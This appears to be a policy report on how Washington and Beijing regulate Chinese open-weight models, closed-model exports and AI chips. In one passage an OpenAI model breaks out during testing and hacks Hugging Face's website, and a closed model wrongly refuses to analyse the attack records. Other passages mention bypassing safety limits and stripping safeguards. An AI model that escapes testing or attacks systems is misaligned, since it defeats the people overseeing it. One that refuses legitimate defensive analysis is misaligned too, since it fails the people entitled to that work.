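| Government purchase and use | Supply chain law of 2018, annual defence act, state orders | Federal agencies and many states exclude DeepSeek |
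| Use by private firms | Same as hosting | No restriction |
| Business with the developer | Export control law and sanctions | Zhipu is on the Entity List, DeepSeek is not |

### Publishing, hosting and private use

Washington has no practical way to stop Moonshot from publishing its weights from Beijing. Export law matters more for American developers. On 13 January 2025, a week before leaving office, the Biden administration put the weights of certain advanced closed models under export control. *The Open Weight Paradox* points out that the rule excluded weights that a developer had released to the public. The Trump administration then chose not to enforce the rule, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's client note *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). OpenAI could therefore publish gpt-oss worldwide, including in China.

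An American rule would affect hosting most, because so few companies can run a model like Kimi K3 themselves. The closest precedent is the ban on Kaspersky, a Russian antivirus company. In June 2024 the Commerce Department used emergency powers over foreign technology to ban Kaspersky from selling its software in the United States. Existing users could keep the software without penalty, but Kaspersky had to stop sending updates that September, and antivirus software that can't recognise new viruses is soon useless. A similar order against Moonshot could make Amazon and Hugging Face drop K3. Private copies of K3 would stay useful longer than copies of Kaspersky's software did.

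The order might not survive in court. The emergency powers come from a 1977 law that protects the exchange of informational material, and for that reason judges would not let Trump use it against TikTok in 2020. A file of weights that anyone may copy, study and write papers about looks more like a publication than antivirus software does, though a judge could decide that weights are plainly a tool too. Congress could remove the doubt by passing a law, as it did for TikTok. A commentary in Lawfare, a site about national security law, mentions a proposal to make companies liable for hosting Chinese models.

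A ban on private use of Chinese models would rest on the same powers but be much harder to enforce. Bank regulators could ask about the models during their existing inspections, but no one inspects a small startup's servers.

### Government systems

Governments do not face these obstacles when they ban a product from their own computers, since they are only deciding what to buy and use. Texas barred DeepSeek from state devices in January 2025, days after the app topped Apple's download chart. New York and Virginia followed in February, and many other states have since done the same. The federal defence policy act of December 2025 excluded DeepSeek from the Pentagon's systems and from the intelligence agencies' national security systems.

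The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) later ordered federal civilian agencies to remove DeepSeek from their systems, according to Bot Mutiny's *DHS Orders Federal Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI From Their Systems* (2026). The order, dated 24 July 2026, relied on a 2018 law that lets DHS exclude risky suppliers after an interagency council recommends it. DHS did not make the order public until October, as Nagle (2026) noted in *DHS Discloses July Order Stripping DeepSeek AI from Federal Civilian IT Systems*.

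A US order requires federal civilian agencies to stop buying DeepSeek's products and remove the ones they have. Agencies could ask the cybersecurity agency CISA for an exception within 60 days. The order also covers other companies' products if they were "developed using DeepSeek implementations". It does not bind private businesses or individuals, according to The Korea Times' *US orders removal of China's DeepSeek products from federal civilian agencies* (2026).

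DHS's reasons apply much more to DeepSeek's app than to its weights. Most of them concern servers in China, data that the app collects, and the Chinese government's legal power to demand that data. DHS wrote only that the models themselves "may contain malware or other security vulnerabilities". The worry about vulnerabilities has some support, since CAISI found that agents built on DeepSeek's 2025 models were easy to hijack. But although most of DHS's reasons concern the app, agencies must also remove a contractor's product that runs DeepSeek's weights entirely on American servers.

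To comply, an agency has to know what is inside its suppliers' software, which is hard when a seller doesn't disclose the model its product is built on, as with Cursor's Composer 2. The order also names only DeepSeek, so an agency can replace DeepSeek with Qwen. Representative John Moolenaar, who chairs the House Select Committee on the CCP, wants to prevent that with the No Adversarial AI Act, which would ban all foreign adversaries' models from federal systems. The bill had not passed when Moolenaar praised the DHS order in the committee's *DHS Blocks China-Based DeepSeek From Federal IT Systems* (2026).

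### What the Entity List does to Zhipu

The Commerce Department put Zhipu on its Entity List in January 2025, saying the company's AI research helped modernise China's military. The department normally refuses licences to supply companies on the list.

The blacklisting of the Chinese company Zhipu restricts what can be sent to it but leaves Americans free to use its models. In July 2026, an OpenAI model broke out during testing and hacked the website of Hugging Face, an American company, which used a Zhipu model to investigate. Just Security's *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models* (2026) recounts that Hugging Face first gave the records of the attack to a closed American model, which refused to analyze them because its safety rules wrongly flagged the request as hacking. Hugging Face then ran Zhipu's GLM-5.2 on its own machines to analyze the records.

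The listing also has not kept Zhipu from making strong models, though it may have slowed the company. In its November report with the Select Committee, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) cites government testers who judged a Zhipu model to be the most capable open-weight model for hacking so far.

DeepSeek remains off the list for now. In 2025 an interagency committee approved listing the memory-chip maker CXMT and more than 100 other Chinese companies. In June 2026 the government decided to hold off on listing CXMT, DeepSeek and over 100 others, according to a trade bulletin from Shenzhen's commerce promotion centre. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) found that by mid-October the government had listed no Chinese lab over distillation.

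Treasury sanctions would go further than the Entity List, because they can forbid Americans almost any dealings with a company. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said after K3's release that they were "on the table". The effect of sanctions would depend partly on each model's licence. K3's licence requires large hosts to have an agreement with Moonshot, which sanctions on the company would make illegal, so Amazon would have to drop the model. Qwen3's Apache licence requires no such agreement, so a host could argue that running Qwen3 involves no dealings with Alibaba, although its lawyers might tell it to stop anyway.

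### Three weeks without Fable 5

Washington has far more power over American closed models, and used it in June 2026. According to Mayer Brown, an American company had warned senior officials that researchers could bypass the safety limits on Anthropic's newest models and gain unrestricted use of the models' ability to find unknown software flaws and write code to exploit them. On 12 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick signed a letter telling Anthropic that it needed an export licence before giving any foreign person access to its Mythos and Fable models. The rule applied worldwide and covered Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States.

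The letter did not restrict American customers. But *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) explains that Anthropic could not check every user's nationality in real time, so it switched off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for everyone. On 26 June a second letter exempted "certain trusted partners", their foreign staff and Anthropic's foreign staff. The exemption applied only to Mythos 5, so Fable 5 stayed off.

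The department withdrew the whole order on 30 June, and Anthropic said it would begin restoring access the next day. According to the Shenzhen bulletin, Anthropic agreed in return to look for security risks early and deal with them, work with the government on standards and future releases, and report malicious activity.

The order's legal basis was new. In 2009, 2011 and 2014 the Commerce Department had advised companies that using software on someone else's server was not an export, as long as no technology or source code was transferred. Under the June letter, that kind of access counted as an export. Congress was considering a Remote Access Security Act to let the department regulate remote access, which suggests that legislators thought it lacked the power. The letter also relied on a rule about military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia, but it covered users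 in Canada and Germany. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued, and the order was withdrawn before the legal question was settled.

The episode showed foreign companies that Washington could cut off a paid American service overnight, even in allied countries, because of a danger unrelated to them. Ng said it pushed many countries towards open weights. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, strongly objected to the government choosing a company's customers. OpenAI had just had to limit its own GPT-5.6 to vetted partners. Another commentary in Lawfare calls it a fallacy that the United States can win most of the economic benefit of AI by reserving its best models for itself.

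It is much harder to tell how many foreign customers changed their plans. Chinese models' share of the tokens American companies used on OpenRouter was especially high in the first week of July, just after the order ended and before K3 came out. That is consistent with a loss of confidence, but the share had been rising since January, and these customers were American. Most users probably returned, because the outage was short and few models could replace Fable 5 for difficult work. Cautious users now have a good reason to keep an open-weight model in reserve.

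### The argument after Kimi K3

Moonshot launched K3 on 16 July, 16 days after Commerce withdrew its order. Officials in Washington, who had been arguing about foreigners' access to AI models, now had to decide which models Americans could use. Fedasiuk (2026) wrote in *How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI* that K3 squeezed a year of unresolved policy debate into one news cycle.

Officials immediately accused Moonshot of training K3 on Fable 5's answers. "Open source is not open season on American IP," said Bessent. Moonshot denied it, and this accusation was weak. Nathan Lambert, who co-wrote the study of Hugging Face downloads, thought Fable 5 had probably come too late to affect K3. Fable 5 had also been switched off for most of the month before K3's launch. The September advisory from the NSA, CISA and FBI made a broader claim about distillation since late 2024, which is easier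 to believe.

According to Just Security, officials considered several measures:

- "export controls" on what American companies bring in, a puzzling use of the term
- a declaration of national emergency to restrict transactions in Chinese models
- a ban on Chinese models in government systems
- warning letters from intelligence agencies and financial regulators
- disclosure requirements for companies that use the models
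- informal pressure, such as hostile hearings in Congress

Technology companies lobbied hard against broad restrictions. At first, 179 AI companies signed a letter asking the administration not to restrict Chinese open-weight models, and OpenAI, Google, SpaceX and Amazon joined later. Lawfare counted Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and more than 230 others among the eventual signatories. OpenAI's signature is the most surprising, because cheap Chinese models compete with its main product. Amazon, Microsoft and Google had simpler reasons to sign, since they sell access to Chinese models.

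Anthropic did not sign. It said that it opposed a "blanket ban on open-weights models" but wanted rules against distillation by companies based in an authoritarian rival state. Just Security reads this as an indirect way of getting rid of Anthropic's main open-weight competitors, and argues that companies that complain of stolen technology should go to the International Trade Commission, which can already keep infringing products out of the American market. Anthropic's position would help its business, but that doesn't make it wrong. A trade case would also be hard to win because, as Chan (2026) explains in *Why Washington fears China’s open-source AI*, a Brookings commentary, it is difficult to tell organised copying from ordinary use.

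The government restricted its own purchases but did not impose a general ban. The agencies published their advisory, and the House committees finished the inquiry they had begun in April. Meanwhile, American labs made their models harder to copy. Zhou reports that Anthropic stopped users from editing the record of a conversation, which made it harder to extract Claude's reasoning.

### Is Qwen like a Huawei radio?

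The November report of the House Homeland Security Committee and the Select Committee opens with a comparison to Huawei. In 2012 the House Intelligence Committee warned that equipment from the Chinese manufacturers Huawei and ZTE threatened American networks. Small rural carriers kept buying the equipment because it was cheap and worked well, and Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to "rip and replace" it. The chairmen tell a similar story about the Chinese drone maker DJI. Police departments, farmers and power companies were already flying its drones when the government restricted new foreign models in December 2025.

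Smalley summarises the committees' 12 recommendations. The committees want an American open-weight initiative, a standard for recording where a model comes from, systematic testing of Chinese models, and an "AI bill of materials" listing the models inside a product. They would also bar Chinese models from federal contract work and from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure. Under that rule, an electricity company might have to remove Qwen from its control room, but Airbnb could still use it to summarise support calls.

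The comparison with Huawei explains quite well how Chinese models spread, since both products were cheap and good enough, and individual buyers had little reason to weigh a national risk. It is much less useful for understanding how to remove them. A Huawei radio is easy to find, because it is a branded box on a tower at a known address, but replacing it takes new equipment and a crew. A Chinese model is hard to find, because anyone can rename it, train it further and build it into another product. Once a company knows it has one, replacing it is usually fairly easy, as DoorDash told the committees. The chairmen themselves write that replacing models takes "months of work", while replacing telecoms equipment takes years.

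A telecom network also continues to depend on its supplier for parts, repairs and software updates. Much of the worry about Huawei concerned the ongoing access this gives the supplier, which a downloaded model doesn't require.

Even with equipment, American rules have often stopped new sales but let customers keep installed products. On 26 June 2026 the Federal Communications Commission banned further imports and sales of older equipment from Huawei, ZTE and three other Chinese companies for uses that affect national security. Users may keep what they have, according to the Shenzhen bulletin. The same approach would work faster on AI models. Telecoms equipment can stay in service for a decade or more, but a language model seems outdated after a year. If American hosts could not offer new Chinese releases, most companies would replace the old ones without being ordered to, provided somebody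 else sold a better model.

Governments that force companies to remove equipment may also have to compensate them. Two days before the American rule, a Danish court decided that an order to remove Huawei equipment from a national fibre network amounted to expropriation, and told the state to pay the owner, TDC NET, about $12 million. A company that had to give up Qwen would lose no equipment, but it would have to test a replacement and pay more to run it.

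### What a ban would cost and whom it would reach

The simplest argument against a ban is the higher cost of American models. Chan estimates that Chinese models have about 90% of the capability of American ones for a fraction of the price. The committees accept much of this, and they found that the United States has no competitive open-weight alternative at the price and quality customers want.

If the main worry is hacking, a ban would also restrict the wrong people. Criminals would ignore it, while companies like Hugging Face that use the same models for defence would obey it. The dangers are still serious. The House Homeland Security Committee describes break-ins at several of South Korea's largest banks in late September and early October 2026, in which the attacker reportedly used a Chinese hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model. It also says anyone can strip the safeguards from Zhipu's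 model for a few thousand dollars of computing. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) argues for keeping a mix of open and closed models, partly so that defensive tools can spread widely.

Many opponents of a ban still support regulation. Just Security proposes that every capable model, American or Chinese, be tested for risks of hacking, biological weapons and loss of human control as a condition of entering the American market. China would have little basis for objecting, since it already makes developers pass tests before they offer a chatbot to the public. Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* calls a ban "a terrible idea" but also rejects any exemption for open models. Anthropic and the companies that signed the industry letter also seem to have some common ground, since Anthropic wants tests for all sufficiently capable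 models and the letter accepted "proportionate safeguards".

Testing models is fairer than banning them but no better at reaching private copies, even if testers later find a flaw. Testing the published version also shows little about how the model will behave once someone has removed its safeguards. Khawam argues that export controls can still work after publication, but only at certain chokepoints. One is the supply of chips. In November the Commerce Department tightened its rules on data centres that serve Chinese companies, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Such limits can weaken only future Chinese models.

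The most widely supported idea is to give American companies better American models to download. In September Congress advanced a bill to promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026). In October the Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models* (2026) proposed a legal safe harbour for open weights. Two senior House Republicans have also urged Trump to back cheap American models, according to The Jerusalem Post's *US Republicans urge Donald Trump to boost AI to counter China models*. This could separate the two countries' models more thoroughly than a ban would. If an American lab published a model as good and as cheap as Qwen, companies like Airbnb would have little reason to download the next Chinese release, and nobody would have to search their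 servers for Chinese models they had already downloaded.

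## Whether China's strongest models will stay downloadable

Premise 4 of the integration argument was that developers will keep publishing their strongest models. Washington can make American companies wary of downloading the next Qwen model, but Alibaba and the Chinese government decide whether its weights are released. In November 2026 two leading Chinese developers made opposite choices. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November, and a month later it led the open-weight models on an independent index, according to Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026). In mid-November Alibaba launched Qwen4-Max without releasing the weights, according to Bloomberg's *Alibaba Unveils New Flagship AI Model in Riposte to US Rivals* (2026).

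By then, both companies were subject to a new rule. On 16 October, China's commerce ministry, MOFCOM, began requiring companies to register before exporting certain AI technologies, and proposed putting the largest models under export control.

### What a lab gains by publishing

A Chinese lab loses fewer foreign sales by publishing a model than an American lab would. The Ohio insurer, for example, would probably never send customers' claims to a server in Hangzhou, however little Alibaba charged, but it will run Qwen3 on a server in Virginia. TechRepublic's *China Considers Export Controls on AI Models, Training Data and Chip Technology* credits downloadable weights with helping Chinese models spread abroad.

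Labs that are short of chips have another reason to publish their models. A lab like Moonshot, which could not meet the demand for K3 on its own, loses little when an American company hosts the model for users it can't serve, and more people get to know the model. This reason would weaken if Chinese labs could buy all the chips they wanted.

Publishing also brings in engineering work from outside the lab, as it did with K3. Chinese labs borrow from one another; Moonshot's K2, for example, closely followed the published design of DeepSeek's V3. Liang Wenfeng, who founded DeepSeek, told the Chinese outlet 36Kr in 2024 that a lead built on secrecy would be temporary, and that good engineers enjoy seeing others build on their work.

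Baidu made its Ernie 4.5 model downloadable because its rivals had released theirs, and it is hard to charge for a closed model when a better one is free. In 2024 its chief executive, Robin Li, had argued that closed models were the better business. Then DeepSeek released R1, and in February 2025 Baidu announced that it would publish Ernie 4.5, its next model. It did so that June.

### What publishing costs

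The main drawback of releasing a model's weights is that the lab has to compete with everybody who hosts the model. Hosts running the same file offer nearly the same product, so customers can pick the cheapest, and the price falls towards the cost of renting chips. That leaves the lab little money to train its next model. Open-weight models account for only about a quarter of spending on OpenRouter, and some of that goes to hosts that don't train models.

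Moonshot tried to get some of that money back through K3's licence, which requires large hosts to sign a separate agreement. The file stays public, and Moonshot can charge for large-scale hosting. Users lose very little by this.

Investors may push labs further in this direction, because new shareholders will want to know how a company makes money from models it gives away. Moonshot plans to list its shares in Hong Kong in the first quarter of 2027, according to *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球* in the Chinese magazine Nanfengchuang (2026). DeepSeek has reportedly raised $15 billion from Tencent and the battery maker CATL (Stan, 2026, *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use*).

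Some companies have already gone back to closed models. Baidu published the weights of Ernie 4.5 but not those of Ernie 5.0. Alibaba never published the weights of Qwen2.5-Max or Qwen3-Max, the largest models of their generations. It sold access to them through its cloud and released the smaller models openly. It later published a version of Qwen3.8-Max, which has more than 2 trillion parameters. Keeping Qwen4-Max closed therefore looks more like a return to Alibaba's earlier practice than a break with openness.

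Alibaba keeps its best model closed while Moonshot releases its models, likely because Alibaba has the servers and sales staff to sell its model itself and Moonshot depends on others to spread its models. One might expect the reverse, since a cloud company could give away models to sell computing power and a startup has reason to guard its only product.

Alibaba may still publish Qwen4-Max. Moonshot released K3's weights 11 days after launching the model, and K3.1 Pro's after 12 days. A lab could easily extend that delay to six months, selling the model while it is new and publishing it when a better one is ready. Premise 4 would then be true only of each lab's second-best model, which would be a much smaller problem for Airbnb than for Anysphere.

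Safety is the other reason to stop releasing weights, because people who download a model can strip out its refusals. In July 2025 Mark Zuckerberg, whose company had done the most to popularise open weights, wrote that Meta would have to be careful about what it published. Moonshot tried a compromise with K3.1 Pro by removing material about cyberattacks from its training data. The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026) reports that this lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. The previous model had scored 33%. Leaving out the obvious material evidently doesn't remove a skill like this, so a lab would have to withhold the weights if the skill became dangerous enough.

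### Official support and second thoughts

The Chinese government has encouraged open source for years. The 2021 five-year plan was the first to mention it, and the State Council's "AI Plus" policy of August 2025 called for a thriving open-source ecosystem. President Xi Jinping urged open source and sharing in his opening speech at the World AI Conference in July 2026. Officials had good reasons for this, because free models win goodwill abroad and help Chinese factories and hospitals adopt AI quickly.

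At the same time, Chinese officials were discussing limits. On 7 July Reuters reported that they had met AI companies about export restrictions or licences for advanced models, possibly including open-weight ones. A summary of that report by RANE (2026), a risk-analysis firm, adds that officials might make leaking a company's private AI technology an offence under the National Security Law and restrict funding for startups. Two weeks later the Financial Times reported that the commerce ministry was consulting Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu, according to Trivium China's *China is still mulling model controls* (2026). Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China's AI Export Controls* describes options ranging from light registration for basic tools to keeping the most capable future models inside China.

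Hacking was probably part of the worry. RANE notes that Zhipu's GLM-5.2 was almost as good as Anthropic's Mythos at finding software flaws, and Washington had cut foreigners off from Mythos in June. Beijing may well have wondered why Chinese companies were giving away such a model when Washington was treating one as a weapon. According to TechRepublic, the companies replied that tighter controls would slow innovation and make it harder for them to compete abroad.

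### A draft and a duty

The result was Announcement No. 48 (*商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号*, 2026), which China's commerce ministry (MOFCOM) and science ministry issued on 16 October. It does two separate things, and neither is a general ban, although Chinese commentators soon wrote about a "Chinese AI ban".

It proposes adding 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, to the export catalogue that gave Beijing a say over TikTok in 2020. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, the catalogue has a prohibited part and a much longer restricted part, and other laws govern how officials review applications. The public could comment on the proposal until 15 November. No final version seems to have appeared by early December.

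The announcement also requires companies to register on a ministry website before exporting any of the 40 technologies. The requirement took effect the same day, covers exports that had already begun, and lasts until the revised catalogue replaces it. It applies when a company transfers ownership of the technology abroad, licenses it for use abroad, or comes under foreign ownership or control, and in any other case the ministry specifies. Companies must give the exporter, recipient and destination, along with the technology's purpose and value. The ministry's published answers, reproduced in Wallstreetcn's *两部门：拟禁止、限制出口人工智能、生物医药、光伏三个领域40项技术* (2026), leave exporters to judge for themselves whether the requirement covers them.

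The annex defines the technologies. Token Runner's *Beijing's Turn* (2026), which quotes it item by item, records that a large model is restricted if it meets any one of these conditions:

- Its developer used at least 10^26 operations (single calculations) to train it.
- It has at least 2 trillion parameters.
- It ranks in the global top ten on mainstream public evaluations at the time of export.

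The compute limit is high by Chinese standards. Training operations are commonly estimated as six times the number of parameters a model uses for each token, times the number of tokens in its training data. DeepSeek's V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only about 37 billion of them for each token, and it was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. The estimate is therefore 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion, or about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, roughly a thirtieth of the limit. Many large Chinese models also save computing power by using only some of their parameters for each token, so the limit on parameters will probably catch some that the compute limit misses.

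According to Nanfengchuang, Kimi K3, Qwen3.8-Max and Ernie 5.0 all have more than 2 trillion parameters. DeepSeek V4 Pro has 1.6 trillion but ranks in the top ten. That ranking would have been enough to restrict it if DeepSeek had not already published the model. Whether a model meets the ranking condition can change as competitors release better ones, so the same model could need a licence in March but not in June.

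The draft would also restrict any model trained on China's "important data", whatever its size, and ban the export of models trained on its "core data". China's 2021 Data Security Law defines core data as data bearing on national security, the lifelines of the economy, important aspects of people's livelihoods or major public interests. Regions and industries draw up their own lists of important data.

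The draft would also restrict agent systems that can, for example, coordinate at least 60 agents at once or choose accurately among at least 200 outside tools. It would ban technology for using AI to generate malicious code. It would restrict AI tools that help find software flaws, which may affect general models that are good at finding them.

### A model with 2.8 trillion parameters

Suppose a Chinese lab has finished but not released a model the size of Kimi K3. At 2.8 trillion parameters, it exceeds the parameter threshold, so its computing power and ranking don't matter. What the lab may do next depends on how the model would reach foreigners.

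| What the lab does | If the draft takes effect | Under the duty now in force |
|---|---|---|
| Sells access from servers in China | No licence | Probably no registration |
| Publishes the weights | Automatic licence | Registration |
| Installs the model on a foreign customer's servers | Ordinary licence, which officials can refuse | Registration |
| Runs the model in its own cloud abroad | Automatic licence in lower-risk cases | Registration if a foreign company receives the right to use it |
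| Lets people keep using weights it has already published | No licence | No registration |

According to the ministry's answers, the controls apply in these cases only if restricted technology leaves China. They don't cover Americans who use the model through an API or app, because the weights stay in China and only questions and answers cross the border. Lightweight versions that run on a customer's own device are also exempt.

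Publishing the weights makes them available abroad to everyone at once. The announcement exempts only technology that is already public, so a first release needs a licence. The ministry promises to grant it automatically and describes the process as close to "export on filing". Caixin's *中国限制或禁止出口AI、生物医药和光伏三领域共40项技术* (2026) also distinguishes past releases, which are exempt, from future ones. The American rule of January 2025 used the same figure of 10^26 operations but did not cover published weights.

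The controls are strictest on private installation. If a bank in Dubai wanted the unreleased model in its own data centre, the lab would need the ministry's approval before serious negotiations, as ByteDance did for TikTok's algorithm, and again after signing the contract. Careful foreign customers also like private installation best, because no data leaves their building. The lab could avoid the ordinary review by publishing the weights for the bank to download, so the draft gives a lab with a foreign customer waiting an extra reason to publish.

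Kimi K3 is in the last row of the table because its weights are already public, and the draft would not affect existing copies. It is less clear whether Moonshot would have to register the separate agreement that a big American host needs. Such an agreement licenses Chinese technology for use abroad, which is one of the cases that require registration. The exemption for public technology ought to apply because the host already has the weights, but the announcement does not define open source, and some lawyers would say that a licence with commercial conditions doesn't qualify.

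### A filing system or a switch

Chinese officials and state media present all this as light regulation. Xinhua's *China mulls banning, restricting export of some AI, biomedicine, photovoltaic technologies* (2026) reports the ministry's statement that adjusting the catalogue has been routine since 2001 and that this revision targets no particular country. *谭谈：“中国AI禁令”是怎么回事* (2026), a post by Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account linked to the state broadcaster CCTV, quotes two lawyers who joined discussions of the draft. They said that officials had revised the technical limits over several months to keep up with the industry, and that the published version included many of the companies' suggestions.

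The first cases support this account. By 22 October, six days after the announcement, DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered, according to the same post. Stan's English version, in which the two companies "obtained open-source and overseas licensing rights", makes registration sound like permission. In the Chinese text, they completed the formalities and then went ahead with open release and licensing abroad. DeepSeek had not commented, so the evidence that it registered comes from a state-linked account. The evidence for MiniMax is stronger, because the company told the Hong Kong stock exchange on 23 October that it had registered the open release and overseas licensing of some of its models, as Token Runner records. Moonshot's release of K3.1 Pro two weeks later is further evidence that the duty has not stopped publication.

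None of these cases tested the licences, which will not exist until the revised catalogue takes effect. Approval would stay automatic only as long as the ministry chose to keep it so. Under the draft, a lab would have to apply before publishing a top model, and officials could delay the application. They could also change the procedure in a later notice, without writing new limits or arguing about which models matter, because the catalogue would already specify the limits and the models they cover.

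China's controls on rare earths show how that can happen. In April 2025, during a tariff fight with the United States, China began requiring export licences for seven of these metals and for magnets containing them. It did not ban exports, but approvals came slowly. Magnet exports in May were about three quarters lower than a year before, and Ford had to stop work at a Chicago factory for a week. Shipments recovered after the two governments made a truce.

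The vague parts of the draft may matter as much as the licences. No lab that trains on trillions of words can be sure that none of them count as important data, and the ministry leaves that judgement to the exporter. When Chinese internet companies had to make similar judgements about the nine categories of forbidden content, they deleted too much. A cautious lab might keep a model private because its lawyers could not rule out a problem, without any refusal from officials. The two lawyers in the Yuyuan Tantian post said that companies now mainly wanted clearer operating instructions.

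Beijing has a good reason not to block downloadable releases. Blocking one to hurt American companies would also deny the model to every developer in Asia and Africa whose goodwill China wants, because a file can't be published for some countries only. Beijing can choose between countries when it licenses private installations, for example by approving one in Dubai and refusing one in Dallas. The ministry has promised easier terms for members of the World AI Cooperation Organization, a body that China set up.

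Such a ban would also push foreign users towards Chinese servers, since the draft doesn't restrict APIs or apps. Reuters wrote that this exception could let DeepSeek and Alibaba keep expanding abroad "while giving Beijing greater oversight". API access appeals to Beijing because it brings in revenue and because China could cut it off as quickly as Washington cut off Fable 5. But many American companies use Chinese models only because they can run them in the United States. If new weights were no longer available, Airbnb would be more likely to switch to an American model than to send its guests' messages to a company in Hangzhou.

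In 2026, the rule therefore works much like a filing system. The government could realistically use it to block releases, but doing so would have serious drawbacks. So far, Chinese companies have kept more top models private for business reasons than the government is known to have blocked. If the best Chinese weights become unavailable over the next year or two, a business decision like Alibaba's is the more likely cause. Most business use also relies on models far below 2 trillion parameters and outside the top ten, which companies could still publish freely under the official limits unless the models were trained on protected data. *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), an article in the state newspaper Global Times, cites analysts who stress that companies can still export restricted technologies if they comply with the rules.

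### Manus and control through ownership

Beijing also controls who may buy a Chinese AI company. Manus, an agent that does tasks such as research with little supervision, became famous in the spring of 2025. That summer its Chinese makers moved the headquarters and core staff to Singapore. In December Meta announced it would buy the company for between $2 billion and $2.5 billion, according to Nanfengchuang.

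Chinese ministries began an investigation less than two weeks later. In April 2026 the office that reviews foreign investment for security risks prohibited the purchase and told the parties to undo it. Manus announced in August that it had ended the arrangement and would operate independently again. The magazine quotes the Fudan Development Institute, a Shanghai think tank, which described the move to Singapore as going abroad by "taking a bath", meaning that Manus had tried to wash off its Chinese origins before selling itself to an American company.

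When Beijing stopped Meta from buying Manus, it was protecting the team and the software they had built around existing models, rather than the weights of a leading model. One of Manus's founders had said in 2025 that the agent ran on Anthropic's Claude and adapted versions of Qwen, both of which an American buyer could already get. Washington forced TikTok's Chinese owner to sell to mostly American investors, whereas Beijing blocked a sale to an American owner, even though Manus had left China months before.

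According to Nanfengchuang, the affair did a lot to bring about the new export rules. The State Council's regulations on outbound investment, in force since 1 July 2026, cover companies that move their people or shares abroad. Announcement No. 48 also covers the technology itself, and requires registration when the owner of a listed technology comes under foreign control.

This means a Chinese lab that found the export rules too tight could not simply move to Singapore, sell itself to an American company and keep publishing open weights from there. Meta can still download every model that Moonshot has released, but it would need Beijing's consent to acquire the team that could build the next one.

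## Chips, cloud computing and researchers

To build its next model, Moonshot will need thousands of advanced chips, software that makes them work together, and researchers who know the latest methods. American companies and universities have long supplied Chinese labs with much of all three. Governments can interrupt that supply more easily than they can stop a published file from spreading, because chips have to be shipped across borders and researchers need visas.

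### What Washington lets Nvidia sell

In October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that runs export controls, began requiring licences to send China the most powerful AI chips and the machines for making them. It normally refused to grant these licences. BIS now measures a chip mainly by its total processing performance (TPP), the trillions of calculations it can do per second multiplied by the number of bits in each number it works on. Nvidia's H200 does about 989 trillion calculations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 15,800.

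Nvidia first responded to the controls with the A800 and H800, which calculated as fast as its best chips but exchanged data with other chips more slowly. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) extended the controls to both chips a year later. Nvidia then designed the H20 for China. It has much less computing power but plenty of memory, so it is better suited to running models than to training them.

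The H20's history shows why Chinese buyers might not want to rely on American permission. In April 2025 the Trump administration told Nvidia that it needed a licence for the H20 too, which stopped sales. The administration reversed this in July, and in August Nvidia agreed to give the government 15% of its Chinese H20 revenue. By then Chinese officials had summoned Nvidia over alleged security risks in the chip and were discouraging companies from buying it. Nvidia sold only about $50 million worth of H20s in the following quarter.

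In December 2025 Trump said Nvidia could sell China the H200, a much more powerful chip. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put this into effect in January. BIS would consider applications case by case for chips with a TPP below 21,000, if exports to China did not exceed half the number sold to American customers and an independent American laboratory tested samples first. The chips therefore pass through the United States on their way from the factory in Taiwan, and the US government collects a 25% tariff on them. Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips remained off limits.

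In *A Changing Export Control Landscape*, a think tank memo, Tang and Tran (2026) estimate that the H200 is about six times as powerful as the H20. They cite an estimate that China could buy nearly a million H200s under the policy, more than twice the number of comparable chips its own factories were likely to make that year.

### What Beijing lets in

Very few H200s arrived in China at first. *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals* (Quaggin, 2026) reports that Commerce had cleared about ten Chinese buyers, including Tencent and ByteDance, but a senior official told Congress in July that shipments were "trivial". Beijing was holding them up until August, when it approved the first deliveries, again case by case. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reports that each company's allowance was thought to be up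 to 100,000 chips, but most had to stay outside the mainland.

Nvidia sold $2.4 billion worth of licensed chips to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October, then stopped shipping them, according to *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), a Reuters story published by AsiaOne. Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, gave no reason. The story also reports that about 600,000 H200 chips were in Hong Kong awaiting Beijing's approval, and that several big internet companies had received about 10,000 each.

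Those figures are hard to reconcile. At about $27,000 each, the price Reuters reported at the start of the year, $2.4 billion would buy about 90,000 chips, and 600,000 would cost $16 billion. The Hong Kong stock may include chips Nvidia has not yet booked as sold, or the estimate may be much too high. Either way, Beijing was keeping out more American chips than it let in, while Chinese companies badly wanted them.

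American officials hoped that selling the H200 would keep China dependent on American technology. Tang and Tran doubt it will. They expect Beijing to use the chips as a stopgap while Chinese factories expand, and they mention reports that some companies could import foreign chips only if they also bought domestic ones. In 2022 only Washington could cut off the supply, but by 2026 Beijing had started to do without American chips before Washington could withdraw them again.

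### Renting chips in Malaysia

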